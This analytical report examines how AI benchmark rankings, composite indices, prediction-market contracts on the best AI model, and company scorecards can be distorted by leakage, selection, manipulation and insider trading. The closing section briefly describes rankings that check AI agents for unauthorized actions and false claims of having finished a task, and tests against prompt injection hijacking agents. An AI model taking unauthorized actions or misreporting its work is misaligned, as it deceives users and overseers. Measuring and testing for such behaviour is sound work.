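The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the record. But models were passing some problems they should have failed, including 31 that GPT-5.2 solved and OpenAI considered almost impossible. These were worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months.

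Leaked answers could explain some of these passes. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. To test what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so the strongest cases were also checked for this.

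This is good evidence of leakage, but OpenAI did not publish how many of the problems each model had been trained on. It says that models trained on a problem were more likely to solve it, but not how much more likely. The results therefore can't show how much leakage raised any model's score, or whether it changed the models' ranking.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark on 23 February 2026 and asked other labs to do the same. The Decoder pointed to a possible strategic motive, because a leaked benchmark can inflate the scores of competitors, especially open models. However, OpenAI had first noticed the leak in its own model, and it later rejected SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended.

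The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. They judged 34.1% of the benchmark to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026.

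If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so the top-scoring model, at 80.3%, must have passed many broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. By their count, the sound and weakly tested tasks together make up about 75% of it. The model must therefore have earned at least 5 points on tasks with unfairly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions, which it could pass only by inferring, guessing or remembering something it had not been told.

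### Ganhotra's proposal for audit trails

Ganhotra proposes one rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should report a separate score for that part. The rule would also cover internal benchmarks.

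Scoring the sound problems separately could make a large difference. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One solves none of the 82 faulty problems, and the other solves 31 of them. Both score 80% overall, but on the 418 sound problems the first scores 96% and the second 88%. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate this for real models because OpenAI published its findings without saying which problems it had judged faulty, as Ganhotra complains.

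Labs already disclose some of what the rule would require. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a footnote warning that memorization may have affected its SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote when it launched Claude Opus 4.7. But readers can't tell from these footnotes how many points to subtract.

A university group that runs a small benchmark would struggle to pay for audits on OpenAI's scale. Publishing details of a private test may also help labs tune their models to it. And the proposal mostly concerns the quality of each benchmark, so a lab could still report five scores with perfect audit trails and leave out ten worse ones. Labs could limit this by publishing their list of benchmarks before running them, though outsiders would have trouble confirming that the labs hadn't already run them.

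### How a composite index picks a winner

In a composite index, the publisher chooses the tests instead of the labs. Artificial Analysis released five versions of its Intelligence Index between January and October 2026. VentureBeat reports that the January version, 4.0, cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below by adding harder tests. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared. The publisher also chooses when to release a new version, and Artificial Analysis said in September that it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches.

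The September version dropped GPQA Diamond, because the leading models had nearly reached its ceiling, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Version 5, released on 27 October, raised that share to 60%. Private tests make it harder for labs to train on the answers, but also for outsiders to check the publisher's work.

Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index with 58 points, against 57 for GPT-6 Astra. It was ahead by 4 points on each of two tests new to that version: FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with 15% of the weight, and HLE-Diamond, a general exam with 10%. These leads added 0.6 and 0.4 points, which together equal its one-point margin. If Artificial Analysis had instead picked two tests on which the models were level, they would have tied for first.

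GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, which also joined the index in version 5, so not every new test favoured Anthropic. Small changes in weight would probably not have changed which model came first, because erasing a full one-point lead would mean moving 12.5% of the total weight from FrontierCode 2.0 to Terminal-Bench-Science. But Artificial Analysis reports these index scores as whole numbers, so the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to almost 2 points. Six models led at least one of the nine tests, and each would come first in an index that gave enough weight to a test it led.

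The new version also widened the apparent gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. Harder tests, which leave more room between strong and weaker models, are a better explanation than the index's larger private share, although open-weight models may have been tuned to public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private.

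#### When one entry uses two models

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in the index while relying partly on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which raised the question of what a ranking should count as one model. Requests that trigger Fable 5's safeguards on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology can go to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with this fallback switched on and disclosed that it had done so. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

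Other evaluators had to make the same choice. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the service with its refusals and fallbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that a flagged request sent through Anthropic's API was refused unless the evaluator turned on the fallback.

If the 8% of tasks carried average weight and Claude Opus 4.8 solved half of them, counting them all as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 4 points. That is enough to decide first place, since Artificial Analysis put its successor, Fable 5.1, only 3 points ahead of the next model when it took the lead in September, also with a fallback.

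The combined score is the useful one for buyers because it describes the service they get. It is less useful for judging how good a new model is. A company could also combine models purely to climb the ranking. On the version 5 results, a service that sent the science tests to GPT-6 Astra and everything else to Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored almost 60, beating both models without anyone training a new one.

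### Evidence that gaming has limits

Selection and leaks don't necessarily make a ranking useless. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle contests. Entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of a hidden test set, but Kaggle decides the final ranking on another part, which it uses only once. If entrants had mostly learned the quirks of the first part, their scores should have dropped sharply on the second. The study found little sign of this.

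Blum and Hardt had already designed a protection against such overfitting in *The Ladder* (2015). Under their mechanism, the organizer shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again.

Suppose a hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A random set of answers will score about 50%, give or take half a point. On an ordinary leaderboard, a team could submit 500 random sets, keep those that scored above 50% and combine them by majority vote. Because each of those sets is right slightly more often than wrong, the combination would score about 55%, although the team had learned nothing about the subject. With a step of 2 points, the leaderboard would show a new score only if it beat the team's previous best by more than 2 points. From a starting score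 of 50%, a random set would have to beat 52% before the team learned anything from it, which happens about once in 30,000 tries. But the leaderboard also would not show real improvements of less than 2 points, and the gap between the top two models in version 5 of the Intelligence Index is smaller than that.

A lab launch lacks the safeguards of the Kaggle contests. Kaggle hides the answers, scores every entry the same way and settles the result on fresh data. A lab runs many of its own tests, may have trained on the answers and can choose what to publish after seeing the results. The Ladder can't help with a benchmark whose answers are public, because a lab can score its own model as often as it likes. It would suit a private test whose operator controls what labs learn. The Kaggle result also doesn't measure tuning to a format, since both parts of a contest's data contain the same kind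 of question.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of gaming in AI models' scores. It put scores from many benchmarks on one scale of capability, then compared 9 recent benchmarks that at least one major lab had reported with 10 that none had. If labs tuned their models to the benchmarks they report, or reported only those on which their models did well, models should look more capable on the first group. They did, but only by 0.12 units, or about two to three months of progress at the usual pace. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

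With only 19 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also left out systems that developers had built for one particular benchmark, where gaming is most likely. Because it averaged over all models, it can't rule out that a few labs gained much more than the rest. A difference of two or three months is small compared with the progress of recent years, but leading models are often closer together than that.

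## Prediction markets: moving the price, the news and the outcome

Prediction-market prices are the only public AI rankings that change directly whenever someone spends money. A trader who buys contracts on Google pushes up their price, which makes Google look more likely to have the best model. To spread that impression, the trader needs the price to stay up and other people, such as journalists, to repeat it. A trader who only wants to win the bet could instead try to change the ranking that settles it.

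### Whether a pushed price stays pushed

Early experiments suggested that other traders would soon reverse an attempt to move the price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes one, published in 1998, in which the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Because cancelling a bet removes its money from the odds, the experiment mainly tested whether other bettors had followed Camerer, and apparently they hadn't.

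Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tried something similar during the 2000 US presidential election, placing 15 bets in two linked markets on a small academic exchange. They also studied American betting markets of the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look likely to win. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes the documented cases as brief disturbances after which prices returned to normal. It also describes a 2006 laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, in which the other traders expected manipulators' orders to be biased and discounted them, and prices stayed as accurate as before.

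Real cases are harder to interpret. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied a trader who bet heavily on Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election, apparently to manipulate the price. But nobody can observe what the price would have been without those bets, and a trader who sincerely expected Romney to win might have placed the same ones.

Rasooly and Rozzi avoided both problems by placing their own bets at random. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a forecasting site with about 10,000 active users. The questions covered elections, wars, sport and, in many cases, AI. In about a third of the markets, they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In another third, they bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, and they left the rest alone. This opened a gap of about 10 points between the first two groups, which would have closed if other traders had fully corrected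 the prices.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Traders reversed some of the price change, mostly in the first week, but more than half of it remained after two months. The reversal seemed larger in busier markets. Within a week, traders reversed 33% of the change in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the others. They reversed 47% where Metaculus, another forecasting site, covered the same question, and 23% where it didn't. Neither difference is statistically conclusive, but Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted both.

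These markets were small. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points, and the average market had 27 traders. Users could donate their winnings to charity but could not cash them out. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used redeemable money, the researchers moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The results were broadly similar, although Manifold suspended most of these markets before the researchers had a full week of data on all of them.

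#### Why other traders leave it alone

Manifold's pricing rule helps to explain why so much of the push survived. A program called an automated market maker takes the other side of every trade. In the simplest case it holds y yes shares and n no shares, each of which pays one unit of the site's currency if its side wins. The price of a yes share is

n / (n + y)

A trader who spends x units adds x to both reserves, then takes out enough yes shares to bring the product of the reserves back to its old value. If both reserves are 1,000, the price is 50%. Spending about 106 units then buys 201 yes shares and moves the price to 55%.

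If the event has a 50% chance, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the push has an expected cost of only about 5 units. Another trader who knows the true chance can move the price back to 50% and expect to gain the same 5 units. That was worth five cents at the exchange rate during the main experiment, which is little reward for checking a price.

Traders may also mistake the new price for information. In one version of Rasooly and Rozzi's model, each trader's belief is a weighted average of the market price and the trader's own estimate. If a trader's own estimate is 50% and the price has a weight of 0.4, a jump in the price from 50% to 55% raises the trader's belief to 52%, so the trader bets less against the jump. If everyone gave the price a weight of 1, nobody would bet against it. An outside estimate such as Metaculus's gives traders a reason to rely less on the price.

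Traders in contracts on AI rankings can look up which lab currently leads Arena, so a false price should be hard to sustain in the last days before settlement. It should be easier to sustain months ahead, when nobody knows what the labs will release.

### When manipulators make a price more accurate

Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can improve a market's accuracy. Manipulators trade at bad prices, so they lose money to better-informed traders, and the chance to win that money encourages others to become better informed.

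Suppose a trader would have to spend $500 to research the true probability of an event, and the price is 10 cents too high. If the trader could sell only 2,000 contracts at that price, the expected profit before research costs would be $200, and the research would not be worthwhile. If a manipulator is willing to buy 10,000 contracts at that price, the profit rises to $1,000 and the research becomes worthwhile. The trader's sales then correct the price, including any error that was there before the manipulator arrived.

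The argument depends on the reward being large enough. On Manifold it was a few cents, and much of the distortion lasted for months. It also depends on informed traders having enough money to match the manipulator, and on other traders not following the manipulator's lead.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested these last two conditions in a simulation of election betting. They added a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a mistaken view of the right price. The whale moved the price in proportion to its share of the market's money and the size of its mistake. The market usually recovered quickly, but took longer when other traders copied the price or were slow to change their minds.

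They note that much of the older evidence for accurate prices comes from exchanges that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars, whereas Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. That year a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily raised his odds. Trump then won, so a large bet can move the price toward the eventual outcome.

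Even when Hanson and Oprea's argument holds, the correction may come too late for people who have already read the wrong price. A manipulator who wants a headline only needs the price to stay wrong until a journalist quotes it.

### How often the press repeats a price

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, measured how often journalists quote prices that have just moved. They combined 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language articles that mention prediction markets. Using a language model, they found 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds and linked 918 to a specific market. Two people independently checked a sample of 303 and agreed with the model on more than 96%.

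Ibrahim and Zaki then searched the trades and found 44,976 price jumps of at least 5 points that came with unusually heavy buying or selling in one direction. Articles quoted a market's odds at a rate about 33% higher after a jump than in the same market's ordinary weeks. This comparison covers the 951 markets that had both post-jump and ordinary weeks in the data.

Journalists may have noticed the jumps, or the same event, such as a court ruling against a candidate, may have caused both the jump and the coverage. When Ibrahim and Zaki counted only articles published after the day of the jump, the increase was still about 27%. That rules out some coincidences, but a major event can stay in the news for several days.

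Journalists cited only about 1.4% of jumps within seven days, so an increase of a third is also small in absolute terms. The strongest predictor of a citation was how prominent the market already was, which Ibrahim and Zaki measured by its earlier trading volume. They had expected the size of a jump to matter more than the cost of producing it. With the other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in prominence raised the odds of a citation by about 84%, compared with about 17% for the same increase in the size of the jump.

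#### What a cited move would cost

To estimate the cost per news citation, Ibrahim and Zaki first estimated how much trading had typically accompanied a five-point move in each market. They then divided the median of these amounts by the share of price jumps that journalists cited.

| Group of markets | Trading behind a five-point move | Jumps cited within seven days | Trading per cited move |
|---|---|---|---|
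| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% (about 1 in 182) | About $940,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% (about 1 in 14) | About $820,000 |

The figures for the other three groups were also between $0.7 million and $1.0 million. An obscure market is cheap to move but no better value, because journalists are so unlikely to quote it. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the main risk is in the few prominent markets that newsrooms already follow, and that a campaign, an industry group or a government could afford the cost.

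The true cost of influence could be much lower, because the trader can sell the contracts later and may lose only a small part of the money spent on them. It could also be much higher, because real news probably caused many of the jumps that journalists cited, and a jump without news might attract fewer citations. The study can't show whether anyone moved a price on purpose, and Ibrahim and Zaki don't claim that any particular jump was manipulation.

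#### Technology markets

The link between jumps and citations did not replicate for technology markets. Ibrahim and Zaki used the 2024 data to look for patterns and the 2025 data to test them. The citation rate after a jump in a technology market was about 27% above its baseline in 2024, but about 9% below it in 2025. For sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency, the direction of the results was the same in both years. Technology markets may differ because reporters cover product launches directly and have little need to quote odds on them.

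Technology prices were also among the cheapest to move. A five-point move cost a median of $8,144, compared with $110,183 in sports. The technology category covers more than AI contracts, but the results suggest that a lab could move its own odds fairly cheaply and would have no good reason to expect news coverage from doing so.

That may have changed since 2025. CNN and CNBC announced partnerships with Kalshi in December 2025. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, followed with Polymarket in January 2026, and Fox with Kalshi in March. Most of these partnerships started too late to affect the study. If the partnerships put odds on screen automatically, a price could reach an audience without a journalist choosing to quote it.

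Some news outlets already base stories on prediction-market odds about AI. In October 2026 the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 published *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, which reported that Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having October's best AI model and Anthropic 23%. Meta's chance had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched new models. The article treated these odds as a judgement of the companies' strength in AI development and didn't mention how Polymarket would decide which model was best.

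### What contracts on the best AI model pay for

Most of these contracts pay according to Arena's ranking at a fixed time. Under the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the winner is the company whose model leads Arena's text ranking, with style control off, at noon New York time on 31 December 2026. Arena's default table adjusts for style, so a model with long, heavily formatted answers could win the contract for its company without leading the table most visitors see.

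Other contracts use slightly different rules. Accrue, a website that lists such contracts, had two for the end of January 2026. *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* used the default ranking, while *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* used the ranking with style control off, so the two could have paid out on different labs. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* paid out on a single model instead of a company.

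| Contract | Time of the check (New York) | Rule if models tie for first |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, end of 2026 | Noon on 31 December | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies |
| Both January 2026 contracts | Noon on 31 January | Alphabetical order of companies |
| Best model on 17 April 2026 | Noon on 17 April | Alphabetical order of models |
| Kalshi's TOPMODEL | 10 a.m. on the chosen date | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
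| Kalshi's TOPAI | 10 a.m. every day until the end date | No payout for a tie |

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules date from when Arena let models share a rank. A model's rank depended on how many others were clearly better after accounting for margins of error. The highest-scoring model always ranked first, and it shared first place only when another model was too close to separate from it. The contract used the score to break such ties, so it paid out on the highest score however small the lead. Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 goes further by comparing unrounded scores. Traders can therefore win or lose everything on a gap too small to show which model voters prefer.

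A tie for first place can also lead to opposite results under different contracts. Kalshi's *TOPAI* requires a lab to be alone in first place on at least one day, while in Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, from 2025, a tie was enough.

商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a Kalshi market that depends on LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions change regularly, rather than on Arena. Traders bet on which company will lead LiveBench's coding scores on 31 December 2026. In August, they were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 led by about two points. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also saw a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. The gap between the panel's forecast and the market price is not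 evidence of manipulation, since traders may have given more weight to the current leader.

#### How much money is in these markets

AI contracts are a tiny part of prediction-market trading. Dai and colleagues report that combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket reached about $24 billion in April 2026. Polymarket Explorer recorded about $10,000 in trades by 89 traders on the contract for the end of 2026, though it still had months to run.

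Trading volume can also overstate the money at risk. In the equivalent market for December 2025, Polymarket Explorer shows a volume of $447,000 for "Company B", a placeholder that Polymarket could replace with a real company. The trades it lists near the end are at a tenth of a cent per contract, so one for 16,000 contracts cost $16. If the volume figure counts every contract at its $1 face value, traders spent far less than $447,000.

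### Betting on inside knowledge

People who work at AI labs may know in advance how a prediction-market contract will resolve. In December 2025 The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The report added to suspicions that some traders had private information about OpenAI and Google, perhaps because they worked there.

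Those winnings don't prove that anyone had inside information, because many people bet on release dates and some will win by luck or by following public hints. In a later case, the *New York Times* questioned a Polymarket trader's winning bets on US Senate races in November 2026, but *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) found that the trader's broader history suggested other explanations. For the OpenAI bets, the most useful evidence would be whether the same accounts had also lost money on release dates.

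Timing can make a bet look more suspicious. *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) describes a bet of just over $30,000 that Nicolás Maduro would soon lose power in Venezuela. The trader placed it hours before Maduro's capture and won more than $400,000. Twelve US senators then asked the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to protect prediction markets against insider trading and manipulation.

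Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that to win an insider trading case, the CFTC must prove that someone knowingly traded on important private information, or passed it on, in breach of a duty of trust to its source. That could well describe a lab employee who bets on a secret release date, but it would not describe an outsider who worked out the date from public clues. The Information reported that more companies were making sure their rules against trading on confidential information also covered prediction markets.

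Insider trading, unlike manipulation, moves a price towards the truth. If an employee who knows that a model will launch on Thursday bets on that date, readers get a better forecast, but the traders on the other side of the bet lose money and the lab's plans leak out.

Best-model contracts offer similar opportunities. Arena shows a lab the scores of its private variants before the public can see them, so its staff may know the lab is about to take first place. Arena's staff could know too. Some of these people can also influence the result, for example by choosing whether to release a model before or after the deadline.

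### Moving the ranking that settles the bet

A trader can also win by changing the settlement source, the published figure that decides who gets paid. Pushing up a contract's price, by contrast, doesn't change who wins. Dai and colleagues found strong evidence of settlement-source manipulation in a Polymarket contract on bitcoin, the closest case to an attack on an AI ranking.

The contract pays $1 if bitcoin is worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and nothing otherwise. Its settlement price combines prices from many exchanges and closely follows the price on Binance, the largest. A trader who holds contracts on a rise can therefore try to push the settlement price up by buying bitcoin in the last seconds. If the price ends at or above its starting level as a result, each contract pays $1, and the winnings can exceed the cost of the trade.

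After Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026, buying or selling pressure on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract's odds were close to even, when a small push is most likely to change the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds. Traders acting on real news would have caused a more lasting change.

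Dai and colleagues then examined the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 periods. When the late trading went against a side that had seemed at least 90% certain to win, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than the timing of the launch and the quick reversals, because any large late trade can change a close result, whatever its purpose.

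Dai and colleagues doubt that traders who had sold the contracts made the suspicious bitcoin trades to protect themselves against losses, because such traders would normally adjust their positions gradually and would have little left to protect once the result was nearly certain. Many of the suspicious trades came in the final seconds of periods that already seemed decided.

The researchers used blockchain records to see which accounts had made money. They identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators because of their profits in the suspicious periods. These accounts made $8.2 million in those periods and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The accounts' owners are unknown, and profits can't prove what they intended.

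The best evidence came when Polymarket changed its settlement rule. On 7 August it stopped using the price at a single moment and began using an average, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much, and the unusual late trading largely disappeared. Accounts that met the researchers' criteria had made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change, but made about $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Their profits would have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked them for doing well, but luck alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

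#### Whether the same could happen on Arena

A trader can expect to profit from changing the ranking if the expected gain on their contracts exceeds the cost of the change. If vote rigging raised a lab's chance of finishing first from 40% to 90%, each contract paying $1 would gain 50 cents in expected value. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost $440 on a site without defences, which the gain on 880 contracts would cover. They estimated $99,000 for a site that ignores repeated prompts, where a trader would need 198,000 contracts. A market with $10,000 of trading could not supply that many.

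Exchanges also watch large positions. Kalshi's TOPMODEL rules set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader per model. On US exchanges, such levels usually trigger extra scrutiny rather than cap positions. US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation".

Arena's scores have some protection against last-minute manipulation because they are based on all the votes a model has received. Moving a well-established model's score takes thousands of votes, while a few seconds of heavy trading can move the price of bitcoin. The score of a new model that arrives shortly before the deadline would be easier to move because it has few votes. Rigged votes also have a longer-lasting effect than a burst of bitcoin trading, since they count toward the score unless Arena finds and removes them.

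If Arena removes dishonest votes only after the deadline, the correction may come too late. Under Kalshi's rules, revisions to the ranking after the contract expires don't count, although Kalshi can review an outcome before paying. Even if every vote was honest, the timing of Arena's updates could produce different winners on the two markets. This could happen if Arena updates the table at 11 a.m., a Kalshi contract settles at 10 a.m. and a Polymarket contract settles at noon.

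None of the market studies described above documents an attempt to manipulate a contract on AI labs. The closest case is the anonymous forum user's claim, which Arena disputed, to have rigged Arena votes to win bets. Trading records alone might not reveal such an attempt, because the votes and the bets are on different sites. Arena would have to compare suspicious votes with bets placed around the same time, which would be easier with Polymarket's public records than with Kalshi's private ones.

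Averaging would help less here than it did for bitcoin. If a contract used each lab's average score over December, someone who rigged votes on 30 December would gain very little, but someone who rigged them in November would keep the whole advantage. Exchanges could also refund traders when the leading models are too close to separate. Small changes to the ranking would then be less likely to decide who gets paid, although a trader could still try to push the gap just past the refund limit.

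## Rankings built to change what AI labs do

Some publishers create rankings to change the behavior of those they rank. The best-studied example, from economic policy, is the World Bank's Doing Business index, which from 2003 compared how easy each country's rules made it to start and run a small or medium-sized company.

### What happened to Doing Business

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group writes in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* that the Bank meant from the start for Doing Business to create demand for regulatory reform. The first edition covered 133 countries with 5 indicators. The 2020 edition covered 190 countries with 12 indicators, 10 of which fed the overall ranking.

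Governments responded to the ranking, although the Bank had no explicit mandate over their business rules. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which the ranking changed professional investors' views of where to invest, which gave governments a reason to care about their place. Using media coverage and observational data, the paper also found that the index dominated rival measures of business climate and led countries to change their regulations. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the observational data, because governments already planning reforms might also have paid more attention to the ranking. But the experiment measured investors' opinions rather than their actual investments.

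India, which Doshi and colleagues studied in detail, assigned several agencies to improve its rank and climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of the reforms were real, but the index measured India's conditions only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform confined to those cities could raise the rank as much as a national one. Law schools had adapted to the U.S. News formula in much the same way.

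The ranking also became important enough that people inside the Bank had reason to manipulate it. The Bank ended it in 2021 because of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had changed China's data so that it stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied wrongdoing. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data.

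The World Bank had also been selling governments advice on how to improve their Doing Business scores, and a panel of outside economists told it to stop. Business Ready, which replaced Doing Business, began in 2024 with scores for separate topics and no overall ranking.

The index changed countries' rules, and its success gave governments a reason to pressure the Bank. The Bank was vulnerable because it needed their money. The publisher of an AI ranking would be similarly vulnerable if it depended on the labs for income, data or access to models.

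### Two scorecards of AI companies

The two best-known scorecards of AI companies are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published by university researchers led from Stanford. The university group wants its measurements to encourage openness, while the institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. The table draws on both scorecards.

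| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Companies | 9 | 13 |
| Basis | 37 indicators in six areas | 100 indicators of what a company discloses |
| Who scores | Seven outside experts | The research team, after exchanges with the companies |
| Top | Anthropic, C+ (2.66 on a scale up to 4.3) | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| Bottom | Mistral, F (0.33) | xAI and Midjourney, 14 out of 100 |

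For the safety index, the institute's staff collect evidence on each company and pass it to the reviewers. The reviewers grade the areas they know about from A to F, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the six areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed and can't conclude much from Z.ai (0.88) ranking above Alibaba Cloud (0.87). OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3.

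Four of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in December 2025 received a lower grade in July, three kept theirs and only Meta improved. Stricter questions may explain part of the decline, because the institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use.

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, so the fall exaggerates how much more secretive the industry became. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had once published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

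#### Whether the labs changed their conduct

The clearest response to either scorecard came in 2024, when the transparency researchers first asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise in scores. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. Because the index measures disclosure, this counts as real improvement. But a company could also gain points without changing how it worked, by clarifying that it had not used human labour to create training data.

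The gain depended on companies' willingness to take part. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, and Wan and colleagues found that those that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, the index gives companies near the bottom a strong reason to improve, but gives those in the middle or higher almost none.

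Taking part may also improve a company's rank in the safety index. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) all ranked above the four that didn't. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and fell from fourth to seventh. Companies that take safety seriously may simply be more willing to answer 35 questions about it. But the answers also give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, or verify what companies report.

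There is little evidence that the safety index has changed what labs do. Five of the nine companies had published or updated a safety framework, a document that describes how a company will identify and manage severe risks. Approaching legal deadlines in the European Union and some US states are a more likely reason than a letter grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. No company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, although the index has an indicator for such trials. The index may have prevented a worse decline, but nobody can observe what labs would have done without it.

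### Two rankings of how models behave

Company scorecards rely heavily on documents. Two rankings from late 2026 instead record what AI agents do when people give them a task and access to a computer.

Arena's Alignment Index checks visitors' own sessions with agents for unauthorized actions, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims of having finished a task. The security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. Its 17 benchmarks include tests of resistance to requests for help with chemical weapons and to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file take over an agent. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

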